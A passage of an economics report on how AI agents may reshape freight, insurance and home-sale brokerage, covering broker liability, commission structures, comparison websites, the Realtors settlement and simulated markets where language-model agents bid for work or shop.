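The ruling also changed whom brokers are willing to hire. ILG Logistics, in Illinois, had 15,000 to 18,000 carriers to choose from before the decision and now uses a little over 8,000. Its owner, Daniel Ilg, said his lawyer would not let him hire a carrier with poor safety data, however good their working relationship. An experienced human broker might know that a carrier with a bad score has replaced its worst drivers, but that knowledge is no longer an advantage if the broker must follow a safety cutoff, which software can apply just as well. The shorter list may also raise shippers' costs and hurt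 small carriers with too few inspections to prove they are safe.

Checking a carrier's data doesn't always protect a broker from liability. A federal court in Nevada ruled that Aone Brokerage could be liable for a fatal crash in 2022, even though it said it had vetted the carrier, Lucky Transport. Aone's owner admitted knowing that Lucky had a history of passing loads on to others. Lucky did so again, giving the load to a former employee who was still using its fuel card. Brokers that give AI agents access to years of emails and call records may find it harder to argue that they didn't know about a carrier's habits.

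In the July verdict, the jury found that the driver was a "borrowed employee" of C.H. Robinson, although another company had hired him. Albrecht said someone connected to the trial had told him that C.H. Robinson's app on the driver's phone contributed to that finding. Other juries may see it differently. But while close tracking can help a broker notice when a different driver has taken the load, it may also help a jury conclude that the driver was working for the broker.

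## Insurance brokerage: simple policies and complex ones

An insurance broker may look after the same policy for twenty years, whereas a freight broker finishes with most loads in a few days. The insurance broker may also earn a commission every year, even though most of the work comes at the start. Cheap comparison software threatens the later commissions most, because they depend on the customer not looking elsewhere.

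### What the commission pays for

Before a sale, the broker finds out what the customer needs to insure, describes the risk to several insurers and compares their prices and terms. This means filling in a form for a family car, but it can take months for a chemical plant, where the broker may have to persuade a dozen insurers to take a share of the risk. After the sale, the broker updates the policy when the customer's circumstances change, helps with claims and checks the market before renewal. The independent agents who sell much of America's home and car insurance do similar daily work, but they represent several insurers, whereas a broker acts for the customer.

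The customer usually pays only the premium, and the insurer gives the broker a share of it. Suppose the commission on a $2,000 home policy is 12%, or $240 a year. If the first sale takes four hours and each renewal takes half an hour, the broker earns $60 an hour in the first year and $480 an hour after that. Life insurers often pay a commission of more than half the first year's premium and much less in later years, so a life insurance broker has more reason to keep finding new customers.

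Insurers pay brokers because they would otherwise have to spend more on their own sales staff and advertising, and because they owe a commission only when someone buys. Customers seldom object to a charge they don't see, as was the case with travel agents before airlines stopped paying them. But commissions also encourage brokers to steer clients toward the insurers that pay them most. In 2004 New York's attorney general accused Marsh & McLennan, one of the largest brokers, of sending clients to insurers that paid it extra and of arranging fake bids. Marsh settled for $850 million the next year. Large companies often pay their broker a fee in place of the commission, which weakens the incentive to steer.

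### Term life insurance in the 1990s

Until the mid-1990s, Americans who wanted to compare life insurance prices generally had to ask for quotes one at a time. By 1996, several websites took a person's age, health and other details and returned dozens of quotes within seconds. The websites almost never sold the policies, so buyers still had to go to an insurer or agent. They often had to take a blood test as well.

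Brown and Goolsbee (2000), in *Does the Internet Make Markets More Competitive?* (published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2002), measured what this did to prices. They used annual surveys of insurance buyers from 1992 to 1997 and limited their analysis to almost 11,000 policies of the simplest kind, term life insurance lasting five years or less, which pays out only if the customer dies during that time.

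The surveys didn't record who had looked for prices online, so Brown and Goolsbee used a separate survey of nearly 100,000 people to work out what share of each group, such as Californians in their early thirties, had internet access each year. They then checked whether prices fell faster for groups that went online faster, after allowing for age, sex, smoking, policy size and other differences.

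Prices did fall faster for those groups. In California, Virginia and Washington, where almost 40% of people were online by 1997, an identical policy cost 32% less, after inflation, than in 1992. In Alabama, Arkansas, Kentucky and Louisiana, where about 25% were online, it cost 13% less. Brown and Goolsbee attribute a fall of 8% to 15% to the internet, or $48 to $90 on a policy that used to cost $600. They estimate that buyers of new policies gained $115 million to $215 million a year.

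Between 1992 and 1995, prices for term and whole life insurance both fell by just under 7%. By 1997 term prices were 27% below their 1992 level, while whole life prices had hardly moved since 1995. The comparison websites left out whole life policies, which last until the customer dies and include savings the customer can borrow against, because they vary too much for a simple price list. If term prices had fallen after 1995 because early internet users were getting healthier for some other reason, whole life prices should have fallen too. Rising internet use also had no measurable effect on term prices before the comparison sites opened.

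The study doesn't show how much of the saving came out of agents' commissions and how much out of insurers' profits. It also doesn't identify the insurers, so some buyers may have switched to cheaper companies with worse service. Still, the comparison sites lowered prices while the same people as before did most of the selling.

### Comparison websites in Britain

In Britain, roughly 60% of car insurance customers renew, and about 80% of those who switch use a comparison site, according to the House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), a transcript of a hearing with three of the sites' chief executives. That would give the sites about a third of all car policies. *Written Evidence (CIM0037)* from the Digital Comparison Association, the sites' trade body, puts their share of premiums on new car policies at 55–60%.

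The insurer pays the site a fixed fee for each completed sale. Compare the Market, one of the largest sites, earned about £420 million from insurance in the year to June 2025, on premiums of £3.7 billion. It sold about 10 million policies, so the average fee was around £42, or 11% of a £370 premium. That percentage is close to what an American agent might earn on a home policy, even though software does nearly all the site's work. Part of the fee pays for the heavy advertising that made the sites household names, which is the sort of escalating fixed cost that Sutton described.

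The comparison sites have more reason than commission brokers to encourage switching. A broker who earns 12% every year would collect £222 over five years from a customer paying £370 a year. The broker can earn nearly as much by leaving the policy alone as by moving it. A comparison site would collect £42 over the same period if that customer stayed with one insurer and £210 if the customer used the site to switch every year.

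Customers who don't switch pay about 20% more, according to Imperial College research that Compare the Market's chief executive, Mark Bailie, cited at the hearing. On a £370 policy that is £74, which is more than the site's fee. Since 2022 British insurers have had to offer existing customers the same price as equivalent new ones, but Bailie said the gap persists because insurers keep changing which risks they want, and even the best insurers are rarely the cheapest more than 15% of the time. If he is right, customers save more by making insurers compete than they could by eliminating the intermediary's fee.

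The sites' contracts contain parity clauses that bar an insurer from charging less on its own website. Compare the Market's contracts with 32 home insurers used to bar lower prices on rival comparison sites too. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, fined it £17.9 million for this in November 2020, arguing that the wider clauses weakened competition between comparison sites, as they can between hotel booking sites. The Competition Appeal Tribunal later set the decision aside (Willkie, *UK Competition Appeal Tribunal sets aside £17.9 million judgment*, 2022).

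The Competition Appeal Tribunal overturned the decision in August 2022. It found that the CMA had defined the market wrongly, partly by giving too little weight to the other ways people buy home insurance. It also found no reliable evidence that the clauses had raised premiums or commissions, and was especially critical of the lack of statistical evidence, according to HSF Kramer's *CAT sets aside CMA infringement decision on wide MFNs* (2022). The theory may still be right, but the CMA had not measured the effect the theory predicts. The ruling concerned conduct from before stricter British rules took effect, so it did not make such clauses safe to use again, according to Bird & Bird's *Reconciling the CAT's recent judgment on Compare the Market*.

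Price is also easier to compare than quality. The number of home and car insurance products on MoneySuperMarket and its sister sites has risen by 60% since the 2022 pricing rules. The Digital Comparison Association says insurers are creating slightly different versions of their policies to get around those rules, which would be a form of obfuscation. An AI agent could read every version, but it could not tell which insurers pay claims promptly, because insurers have not agreed on how to report this. Bailie told the committee that four in ten insurers had accepted his company's proposed definitions, one in ten had refused and the rest were undecided.

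### The ChatGPT apps and the fall in brokers' shares

Insurance brokers' shares fell on February 9, 2026, three days before freight brokers' shares did. The consultancy MarshBerry calculated that its index of listed US brokers dropped 8.9%. Willis Towers Watson fell 12%, its worst day since November 2008 (Hughes, 2026, *Insurance Broker Stocks Sink as AI App Sparks Disruption Fears*).

The cause was two new apps in ChatGPT. Insurify's compared American car insurance, and the Spanish insurer Tuio's offered home insurance quotes to people in Spain. Divine explains in *Stock Shock* that neither app could sell a policy inside the chat. Someone who liked a quote from Insurify had to go to its website to buy. Insurify's co-chief executive told S&P Global that the market's response was possibly an "overreaction", even though he had an incentive to promote the app.

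Little public evidence shows what the apps have sold since, but they seem to have started slowly. Raphaël Vullierme, whose company WaniWani built the technology behind Tuio's app, said on March 23 that ChatGPT was not good at suggesting insurance apps to people who might want them. Users had to install the app or type its name, so they had to know about it already.

The shares recovered only partly at first. Insurance Journal's *AI Disintermediation* (2026) reported in April that brokers' valuations had largely recovered. But on April 17 the shares of all six brokers that Divine followed were still below their prices before the fall, while the S&P 500 had risen 2.8%.

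Most of these companies had little car or home insurance to lose. Gallagher, one of the six, told investors in March that it placed about $500 million of premiums for households and very small businesses, and considered only $200 million of that more vulnerable to AI. An analyst put the vulnerable part at about 1% of Gallagher's revenue. Thousands of small independent agencies, which are not publicly traded, depend far more on this kind of business.

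US independent agents and brokers earned more than $100 billion in commissions and fees in 2025. Analysts at Bank of America estimated that at least $15 billion of it came from simple business that AI could take over. The full amount is probably higher, because they looked at only six insurers that sell to households and small firms. Agents won't necessarily lose all of this income. The analysts wrote that AI could do a meaningful part of the work of 20,000 to 30,000 independent agents, but they did not predict that the whole trade would disappear.

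Meyer Shields, an analyst at the investment bank Keefe, Bruyette & Woods, thinks people prefer to buy insurance from an agent. He told Divine that only about 7% or 8% of American home insurance comes directly from insurers, thirty years after similar predictions about the internet. This preference may not be universal, since most people in Britain who switch car insurers now use a website. American habits may still be slow to change, because each state has its own rules and agents are good at keeping existing customers.

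### Who holds the licence

Most American states base their licensing rules on a model law from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state regulators. The model law requires a licence for anyone who sells, solicits or negotiates insurance. Soliciting includes urging someone to apply for a particular kind of insurance from a particular company. A chatbot that completes a purchase is clearly selling, and one that tells a driver to apply to a named insurer for car insurance seems to be soliciting. One that only explains what liability insurance covers does not seem to be doing either.

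Only a person or a business can hold a licence to sell insurance, and a business must name a licensed individual who is responsible for following the rules. An AI agent therefore has to work under the licence of the firm behind it. Insurify, for example, is a licensed agency that customers can find through ChatGPT, among other places. Insurers may not pay an unlicensed company commission for work that requires a licence, but an unlicensed AI company might still earn money from advertising or, in many states, from referrals.

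Human agents also have to pass an exam, and there is no equivalent exam for the software. Some states have added other requirements. Colorado, for example, makes insurers show that their AI systems don't discriminate unfairly, and Divine expects this to make a ChatGPT quoting service harder to offer there.

Under the European Union's Insurance Distribution Directive, ranking policies by price or features counts as distributing insurance if the customer can buy one through the website, even indirectly. The company then has to register, but it can use that registration in other EU countries. If it gives a personal recommendation, it must also explain why the policy suits the customer best. A service that provides only general information and takes no further step towards a sale does not need to register.

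British comparison sites are also regulated. They show the price and features of each policy but avoid advising customers which to buy. According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the sites, considers general-purpose chatbots outside its remit, though software built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it. A customer may therefore get a confident recommendation from an unregulated chatbot that has checked three policies, but none from a regulated site that has checked 200.

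Comparison sites want their new competitors to face the same rules. The Digital Comparison Association warns that people who buy through an overseas AI tool will lose access to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints for free. This probably overstates the problem, since a customer could still complain to the ombudsman about a British insurer that refused a claim. Complaints about the recommendation itself would be harder to resolve. If an overseas chatbot picked a policy without flood cover and the insurer correctly refused to pay for flood damage, the ombudsman could do little about the chatbot.

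Like the comparison sites, *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (Fatchett, 2026), a lawyer's article, challenges the FCA's view that people who use general-purpose AI are not receiving regulated advice. In July the FCA's Mills Review recommended that the regulator study these tools within three to six months and decide whether the rules should change. The uses it listed include pensions, mortgages and debt, but not insurance, according to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*. In October the FCA asked AI companies to add clearer disclaimers and said it would work on rules for agents that act on a customer's behalf. It set no deadline for either.

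### Which policies are exposed

Car insurance and term life insurance are the most exposed to AI agents. Millions of people need much the same cover, and an insurer can set a price from a few dozen answers (MoneySuperMarket asks for 49 pieces of information about a driver). In Britain, software already handles most switching between car insurers, so AI agents mainly threaten the comparison sites. In the United States, they threaten independent agents, who still earn renewal commissions from customers who never compare prices.

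Home insurance is somewhat harder. The same site asks 61 questions about a home, and customers can easily misunderstand the answers that matter. Bailie described a customer who disclosed that his windows had no locks, then received a policy that excluded burglary through unlocked windows. The insurer had misread its own data and made the same mistake with 56 other people. An AI agent that compared the policy with the customer's answers could catch this kind of mistake, perhaps more reliably than a busy human agent.

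Small businesses may be next. Their insurance takes longer to buy because the information the form asks for is spread across payroll, accounts and contracts, but an AI agent with access to those records can fill in most of it. Vullierme says some businesses already use agents that look for new quotes at every renewal. Whole life insurance is harder to judge. The websites of the 1990s left it out because they could not reduce it to one price, whereas an AI agent could compare the fees and savings terms in detail. But someone would first have to ask it to, and many people buy whole life insurance only after an insurance agent has persuaded them that they need it.

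Large and unusual risks are the safest business for brokers. A company insuring a chemical plant wants someone to negotiate the wording, persuade reluctant insurers and argue about a claim years later. Vullierme, who sells software for matching risks with insurers, thinks AI will be able to do this even for these risks within ten years. Bank of America's analysts expect large clients to keep their brokers but to understand the market better and pay them less. A client might also use AI to send the same application to twelve brokers at every renewal, which would make its current broker more likely to lose even a complicated account.

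## Home sales: why commissions have been slow to fall

Comparison websites made American term life insurance noticeably cheaper within about two years. Home buyers got similar help around the same time. From the late 1990s they could browse homes for sale online without asking an estate agent for a list, and later websites added past sale prices and automatic valuations. Yet selling a $400,000 home still costs about $23,000 in commissions, or 5.75%, according to an estimate by the advisory firm Alloy Advisors reported in *AI-enabled consumers could challenge real estate commission norms* (Han, 2026).

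### Commission rates since the 1920s

An American seller traditionally agrees to pay a percentage of the sale price to the seller's agent, who passes about half of it to the agent who brings the buyer. The two agents find each other through a multiple listing service (MLS), a shared local database of homes for sale. Few sources record the whole commission, so most of the recent figures in the table cover only the buyer's agent's share. The older and foreign figures come from *Conflicts of Interest and Steering in Residential Brokerage* (Barwick, Pathak and Wong, 2017), and the national ones come from the brokerage Redfin.

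| Where and when | Rate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Boston, 1920s | 2.5% | Whole commission |
| Boston, 1940 | 5% | Whole commission |
| Eastern Massachusetts, 1998 | 2.49% | Buyer's agent |
| Eastern Massachusetts, 2005 | 2.27% | Buyer's agent |
| Eastern Massachusetts, 2011 | 2.39% | Buyer's agent |
| United States, early 2023 | 2.51% | Buyer's agent |
| United States, third quarter of 2025 | 2.42% | Buyer's agent |
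| Britain and the Netherlands, around 2002 | Under 2% | Whole commission |

The Boston rate doubled before the Second World War and then stayed at about 5%. Local boards of estate agents originally set the rate, and in 1913 the agents' national association adopted a code of ethics that told members to "always exact the regular real estate commission". Agents have long been free to charge less, but most have kept to the customary rate.

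The comparison with Britain is a little unfair, because British buyers usually don't have an agent, so the fee pays only the seller's. American sellers have traditionally paid both agents, but even half of a 5% commission is more than the whole British fee.

### More agents, same fee

In Cournot's model, each new broker lowers the fee. *Can Free Entry Be Inefficient?* (Hsieh and Moretti, 2003) studies what happens when brokers can enter freely but all charge the same percentage.

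Autor, in *Lecture Note 9 — Applied Competitive Analysis*, sets out the arithmetic. If a city's agents sell Q homes a year at an average price P and charge 6%, they earn 0.06 × P × Q between them. With N agents, the average agent earns

w = 0.06PQ / N.

Suppose the price of homes doubles and the number of sales stays the same. Total commissions double, and at first so does each agent's income. This attracts people from other jobs, since a licence is fairly easy to get. If they keep coming until agents earn no more than they could elsewhere, the number of agents doubles too. Each agent then sells half as many homes for the same income, while sellers pay twice as much for the same service.

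Hsieh's slides, *The Tragedy of the Commission*, illustrate this with rounded figures for two cities. The last row applies a 6% commission and does not subtract agents' expenses or what they pay their firms.

| | Boston, 1980 | Boston, 1990 | Minneapolis, 1980 | Minneapolis, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a home | $100,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Homes sold per agent | 6 | 3.3 | 7 | 6.6 |
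| Commission per agent | $36,000 | $39,600 | $42,000 | $39,600 |

By 1990 a seller in Boston paid $12,000 in commission, twice as much as a seller in Minneapolis, but agents in the two cities earned the same.

Hsieh and Moretti found this pattern across 282 metropolitan areas between 1980 and 1990. Where rising land prices made homes more expensive, the share of workers who were estate agents rose, each agent sold fewer homes per hour worked, and agents' real wages did not change. Hsieh put the waste at $8.2 billion of the $16 billion that agents earned in 1990, using Athens, Georgia, as the benchmark. Agents spent much of the extra time looking for clients, through cold calls, free pumpkins and notepads with the agent's picture on them. This may win an agent a client from another agent, but it doesn't increase the number of homes sold in the city.

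Hsieh and Moretti could not completely rule out that agents in expensive cities give better service, but buyers there spent only slightly longer searching, and homes sold faster. The housing boom that followed also fits their account. Between 1997 and 2006 the average American home price rose by 83%, and membership of the National Association of Realtors (NAR), the main trade association, grew from 716,000 to 1,358,000.

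A lower rate would reverse some of this. *The Costs of Free Entry* (Barwick and Pathak, 2015) estimates, from a simulation of Greater Boston, that if the commission were halved, each remaining agent would sell 73% more homes and consumers would gain about $2 billion.

By the same reasoning, if AI saves an estate agent ten hours on every sale but the commission stays at 5%, the job becomes more attractive, so more people take it up, or existing agents spend the ten hours chasing clients. C.H. Robinson's shareholders kept much of what that company saved, but in home sales most of the saving could go into more cold calls and giveaways to win clients.

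### What happened to sellers who offered less

Many agents compete for few sales, yet it is difficult for them to win business by charging less. Barwick and colleagues studied 653,475 homes listed in eastern Massachusetts between 1998 and 2011 and found that one reason is steering, in which buyers' agents direct clients away from homes that pay the agent less. The MLS showed the buyer's agent what each seller would pay, but buyers themselves did not see it. On a $500,000 home, a 2.5% share was worth $12,500, of which a typical agent kept $7,500 and the agent's firm took the rest. At 2%, the agent kept $6,000. An agent who wanted the extra $1,500 could avoid showing clients the lower-paying home, or dwell on its faults.

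About 59% of sellers offered a commission of 2.5%, and 31% offered 2%. Barwick and colleagues compared sellers who offered less than 2.5% with those who offered at least that much. Many homes were listed more than once in those years, sometimes with a different commission, so the researchers could compare listings of the same home. They also controlled for market conditions, renovations, and the quality of the agent and the firm. About 65% of all listings sold, and a commission below 2.5% made a home 5 percentage points less likely to sell. The low-commission homes that did sell took 12% longer but fetched about the same price.

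Homes with low commission offers might do worse because sellers who accept a low-commission service are in less of a hurry, or because their own agents make less effort. To test for patience, Barwick and colleagues used the asking price as a sign of it and separately compared sales by the same owner. To test for effort, they paired homes that the same agent had listed in the same year for about the same pay, but with different offers to the buyer's agent. The homes with low offers still did worse, and the effect grew with the size of the gap.

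| Offer to the buyer's agent | Chance of a sale | Time to sell |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2.5% | Baseline | Baseline |
| Exactly 2.5% | 3 points lower | 9% longer |
| Less than 2.5% | 8 points lower | 20% longer |

None of this is a randomised experiment, but steering explains the whole pattern better than either alternative does.

The penalty was larger for clients of new independent firms, whose low-commission homes were a further 2 percentage points less likely to sell. New firms that charged low commissions were also less likely to grow large. They depended on competitors to bring buyers, and those competitors had a reason to show those buyers other homes.

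A seller who could wait might still have saved money by offering a lower commission. Cutting the total commission by one percentage point saved $4,790 on an average home worth $479,000. Low-commission homes took 20 days longer to sell, which cost about $1,400 at the annual ownership cost of 5.3% that Barwick and colleagues used. But some sales took much longer, and a six-month wait cost $12,700. A family that needs the money for its next home may reasonably decide against taking that risk.

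An AI service that works only for sellers can avoid most of this steering by paying the buyer's agent the usual 2.5% and charging less for its own half. But even if it charged nothing, the seller would save only half of the commission.

### When the agent is the seller

A percentage commission is meant to motivate the agent to get a high price. Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, tested this by comparing the homes agents sold for clients with the homes they sold for themselves. After controlling for recorded differences between the homes, agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. The gap was larger where agents had a greater information advantage over their clients.

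Selling a $400,000 home for 3.7% more would bring in an extra $14,800, of which the seller would keep $14,060 after a 5% commission. The seller's agent, who receives 60% of half the commission, would earn an extra $222 for another week and a half of work, so the agent has reason to be tempted to advise the client to accept the first decent offer.

Real estate agents may also buy better homes or look after them in ways that don't show up in the data, which would account for part of the 3.7%. Still, an AI agent that charged a flat fee would have no reason to hurry the seller, and could give a second opinion on an offer for almost nothing. Its advice would have to be good, though, and human agents know some things about a street or a buyer that aren't written down.

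### The Realtors settlement

In October 2023 a federal jury in Missouri found that NAR and several large brokerages had conspired to keep commissions high, and awarded $1.8 billion. The case concerned a rule that required sellers' agents to offer payment to buyers' agents in order to list a home on the MLS. NAR and the large brokerages then settled for a total of over $1 billion (Williams, 2026, *Appeals Court Affirms NAR Settlement, Effectively Ending Commission Lawsuit Saga*). A federal appeals court upheld NAR's settlement on August 19, 2026.

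NAR changed its rules in August 2024. Agents may no longer use the MLS to advertise a payment to the buyer's agent, and buyers must sign an agreement that sets their own agent's pay. Sellers can still pay the buyer's agent, and most of the industry expected them to continue.

Commissions dipped and then partly recovered. The average for buyers' agents rose from 2.36% in the third quarter of 2024 to 2.42% a year later, according to Redfin's *The Average Buyer’s Agent Commission has Risen Slightly*. Redfin has an interest in the subject, and its figures cover only homes its own agents listed and deals involving its partners. Inman's *Buyer's Agent Commissions Rebound In Wake Of Settlement* (2025) explains that Redfin excludes buyers its own agents represented because its fees are unusual. On a $400,000 home, the commission at the latest rate is $360 lower than at the 2.51% average of early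 2023.

Owners of expensive homes did somewhat better. For homes between $500,000 and $1 million, the buyer's agent's rate fell from 2.42% in early 2023 to 2.29% in early 2025 (Michigan Public, 2025). In December 2026, Ostrowski was still writing about why the savings had not arrived, in *A landmark lawsuit was supposed to help homebuyers save money*.

If steering through the MLS had been the main thing keeping commissions high, they should have fallen further. Agents can still phone and ask what a seller will pay, so the new rules may have made steering less convenient without ending it. Many sellers also don't try to pay less. Clever Real Estate, which earns money by matching sellers with agents who offer discounts, surveyed 500 recent sellers in July 2026. *Only 1 in 3 sellers are negotiating agent commissions* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that 33% of those who used an agent had asked for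 a lower rate, and that 93% of those who asked got one. Nearly half of the sellers who got a lower rate cut it by at least one percentage point, which saves at least $4,000 on a $400,000 home.

Not everyone would do so well by asking, since 39% of sellers said they had argued that their home would sell easily. But 65% had interviewed only one agent, slightly fewer than the 70% in a 2014 NAR survey, and 59% did not know they could refuse to pay the buyer's agent. For many sellers, an AI agent may be most useful for writing to ten estate agents and asking each for a discount.

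### What AI has changed so far

Han (2026) reports in *Consumers use AI in homebuying, agents shift to advisor role* that 82% of survey respondents used AI for information about property, and 53% said they would buy a home with no direct human involvement. Only 25% would be very comfortable completing the purchase alone. People risk nothing by answering a survey, so the 25% is probably the better guide to what they would do with their savings at stake.

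Agents complain that clients now arrive with AI-written price estimates and repair lists that ignore local labour costs and customs. *Elliman's AI overhaul raises questions about future of agents* (Wall and Elo, 2026) quotes a New York property analyst who compared this to the early days of satellite navigation, when people were "driving into lakes". Agents have an interest in saying that clients still need them, but a buyer who acts on a bad estimate can lose money.

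Michael Liebowitz, chief executive of the brokerage Douglas Elliman, said in July 2026 that new technology would lead to layoffs at the firm and eventually reduce the need for agents. He was announcing a new AI-powered company at the time, so this was partly a sales pitch. Wall and Elo found that AI was taking over listing descriptions, draft contracts and reports but was not yet pushing agents out of the business. Compass, a larger rival, has spent nearly $1 billion on its technology, far more than a small brokerage could afford. Measured rates show no sign yet of the collapse in buyers' agents' commissions that Citrini Research imagined.

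There is little public data on how many homes AI-run services have sold, but older low-cost services offer some guidance. Barwick and colleagues cite research by the economists Igal Hendel, Aviv Nevo and François Ortalo-Magné on FSBOMadison.com, a Wisconsin website where owners sold their homes without an agent. These owners saved about $1,625, or 0.8% of the price, but took 16 days longer to sell. Purplebricks, a British company that charged sellers a flat fee, entered the United States in 2017 and left two years later. Its low prices won many customers in Britain, but it did not make enough profit to last, and in 2023 it sold its British business to a rival for £1.

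### What underbidding would need

Licensing is a smaller obstacle than it looks. As in insurance, an AI company can work through a licensed firm, and hundreds of thousands of people have passed the exams. Some state laws do more to protect the usual fee. Barwick and colleagues point to laws that require agents to provide a minimum level of service, which make it harder to sell a cheap, limited one. They also point to laws that ban agents from giving buyers part of the commission. Without such a ban, an AI service that received $9,680 on a $400,000 purchase could keep $2,000 and give the rest to the buyer.

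The 2024 rules offer another way to pass on the saving. Suppose two buyers want the same home, and each asks the seller to pay their agent. One has agreed to a $2,000 flat fee and the other to 2.42% of the sale price.

| | Buyer with a flat-fee AI service | Buyer with a traditional agent |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | $393,000 | $400,000 |
| Buyer's agent's fee | $2,000 | $9,680 |
| Seller has left, before paying the seller's agent | $391,000 | $390,320 |

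The first buyer can offer $7,000 less and still win, provided the seller's contract lets the seller keep what the buyer's agent doesn't take. The fee therefore matters to the buyer, which it rarely did when the seller set it in advance. Buyers could also pay their agents themselves, but mortgage lenders generally won't lend money for that, and many buyers have little cash left after the deposit.

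A cheap buyer's service would also need access to homes. Some brokerages, including Compass, have promoted private listings, which they show to their own clients before, or instead of, putting them on the MLS. *The Industry Is Shifting* (Williams, 2026) describes "existential questions" in the trade about whether brokers will keep sharing listings. An AI agent can read every public listing in a city within minutes, but it can't recommend a home that a rival brokerage has kept private. Someone also has to unlock the door for a viewing, though a person paid by the hour could do that for much less than 2.42%.

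Shahidi and colleagues expected AI agents to spread first among sellers, whose preferences are simpler. The Massachusetts figures suggest that savings on commissions may depend more on buyers using them. Homes with a low commission did worst in neighbourhoods where most other sellers offered a high one, so the first sellers to cut the rate took the biggest risk. If enough buyers used AI agents that ignored the commission, sellers who offered a low one would no longer lose many viewings, and more sellers could risk doing so. Commissions might then fall quickly after decades of barely moving, unless the companies behind those AI agents started taking payments from brokers for recommending their listings.

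## Experiments in which AI agents trade and bid for work

So far, AI agents have made few deals with each other for homes, freight or insurance without a person's approval. To find out what might happen if they did, researchers have built artificial markets in which language models trade. They can change one rule and keep the rest fixed, which is rarely possible in a real market. But they also have to invent the customers, costs and rules, and some results depend heavily on those choices.

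### Bidding for jobs in AI-Work

Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, simulated a freelance website called AI-Work, where AI agents compete for small jobs. In each round, an agent either names its price for several jobs or skips the bidding and trains, which improves its later work. Each agent has a hidden skill level and a public reputation, which rises or falls with the quality of the jobs it completes. The website posts a budget for every job and ranks the bids by

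score = reputation^0.6 × (budget / price)^0.4.

Reputation runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a job has a budget of $100 and an agent with a reputation of 0.8 asks for $90. A rival with a reputation of 0.6, which is 25% lower, has to ask for less than about $58, or about 35% less, to get a higher score. The simulation adds some randomness to the scores because real clients don't all want the same thing. In the main test, no agent could take more than three jobs a round.

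Chiu and colleagues ran eight language models against two simple programs that followed fixed rules. The table shows some results after 100 rounds of 16 jobs each.

| Agent | Market share | Average winning bid, as a share of the budget | Bids won | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.0% | 55% | 93% | $727 |
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 74% | 59% | $703 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 73% | 53% | $494 |
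| Fixed rule: bid 90% of the budget | 7.1% | 91% | 34% | $375 |
| Fixed rule: bid 80% of the budget | 5.2% | 80% | 22% | $284 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.7% | 86% | 19% | $212 |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, got the largest share by bidding only 55% of the budget on the jobs it won. This may not have been the best strategy, because it did roughly 40% more work than GPT-5, measured by posted budgets, for 3% more money. AI-Work doesn't charge agents for computing, so the extra work was free. A freight broker could not copy this approach, because most of what the shipper pays goes to the carrier.

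In another test, agents could see the previous round's winning prices and used them to undercut one another. Winning bids towards the end of the simulation averaged 61% of the budget, compared with 71% when prices stayed secret. This happened in every version of the market tested. Agents also trained less, since skill is worth less when the lowest price wins, but that result was weaker and depended on how reputations worked. Clients could counteract it by paying according to quality, which raised their average benefit from 0.31 to 0.66 on the paper's scale.

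These comparisons are more informative than the prices. When Chiu and colleagues raised the weight of price in the formula from 0.1 to 0.9, one group of agents cut its bids from 93% of the budget to 62%. The price level therefore depends largely on a weight the researchers chose, and nobody knows how much weight shippers or home sellers give to price. AI-Work also has no bonds, lawsuits or bankruptcies, so an agent with a poor record loses business but never has to pay for damage.

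In markets where every language-model agent ran on GPT-5, agents told to consider their own skills, their rivals and the rounds ahead won about one and a half times the market share of agents with standard instructions. Brokers that rent identical software might also compete on how well they instruct it, so they could keep slightly more of their fees than the identical firms in Bertrand's model.

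### Whether one agent takes all the work

Because an AI agent can do many jobs at once, the agent with the best reputation can take most of the work. Chiu and colleagues measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all agents have equal shares and close to 1 if one agent has everything. It was 0.70 with a single type of job and fell to 0.24 with 64 types and a separate reputation for each, because different agents could lead in different niches.

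The 100 agents in this test acted at random and did not use language models, so the results reflect the matching rules more than any agent's strategy. Still, they suggest that brokerage would become more concentrated in car insurance, where millions of customers need much the same thing, than in insurance for chemical plants, ships and film productions.

*Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a new competitor enters a market. Ten simulated users put factual questions to six AI models and gradually favoured the models that had given them correct answers. A seventh model joined halfway through. When the newcomer was Qwen3, the most accurate of the seven, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration rose from 1,941 to 2,430, whereas in Cournot's model a new firm makes a market less concentrated. The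 index also rose, from 3,177 to 3,789, when a middling model joined a market that Qwen3 already led. Qwen3 ended up with 58% of the questions, twice the share that its accuracy alone would have justified.

The users were still learning which model was best, so concentration might have risen without any newcomer. There were also only ten users, and they paid nothing for their answers. If they had paid, a model could have kept some of them by charging less.

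### Agents that shop

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) put AI agents on both sides of a market. The researchers, mostly at Microsoft, invented up to 100 customers and 300 restaurants, and ran a similar market for building contractors. A customer might want a plate of crispy flautas, outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches for restaurants, asks the restaurants' agents about menus and prices, receives offers and pays for one. If the restaurant lacks anything the customer wanted, the customer gets no benefit and loses the money.

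GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made nearly the best possible choices when the system gave them the three most suitable restaurants. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, but still better than a program that considered only price and whether the restaurant had the right food.

When the search returned 100 restaurants instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few restaurants however many they found. Gemini contacted all of them, but this didn't help it choose. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it could probably have done better. Even so, the case for AI agents rests largely on their ability to consider more options than a person can, which these agents did not yet use well.

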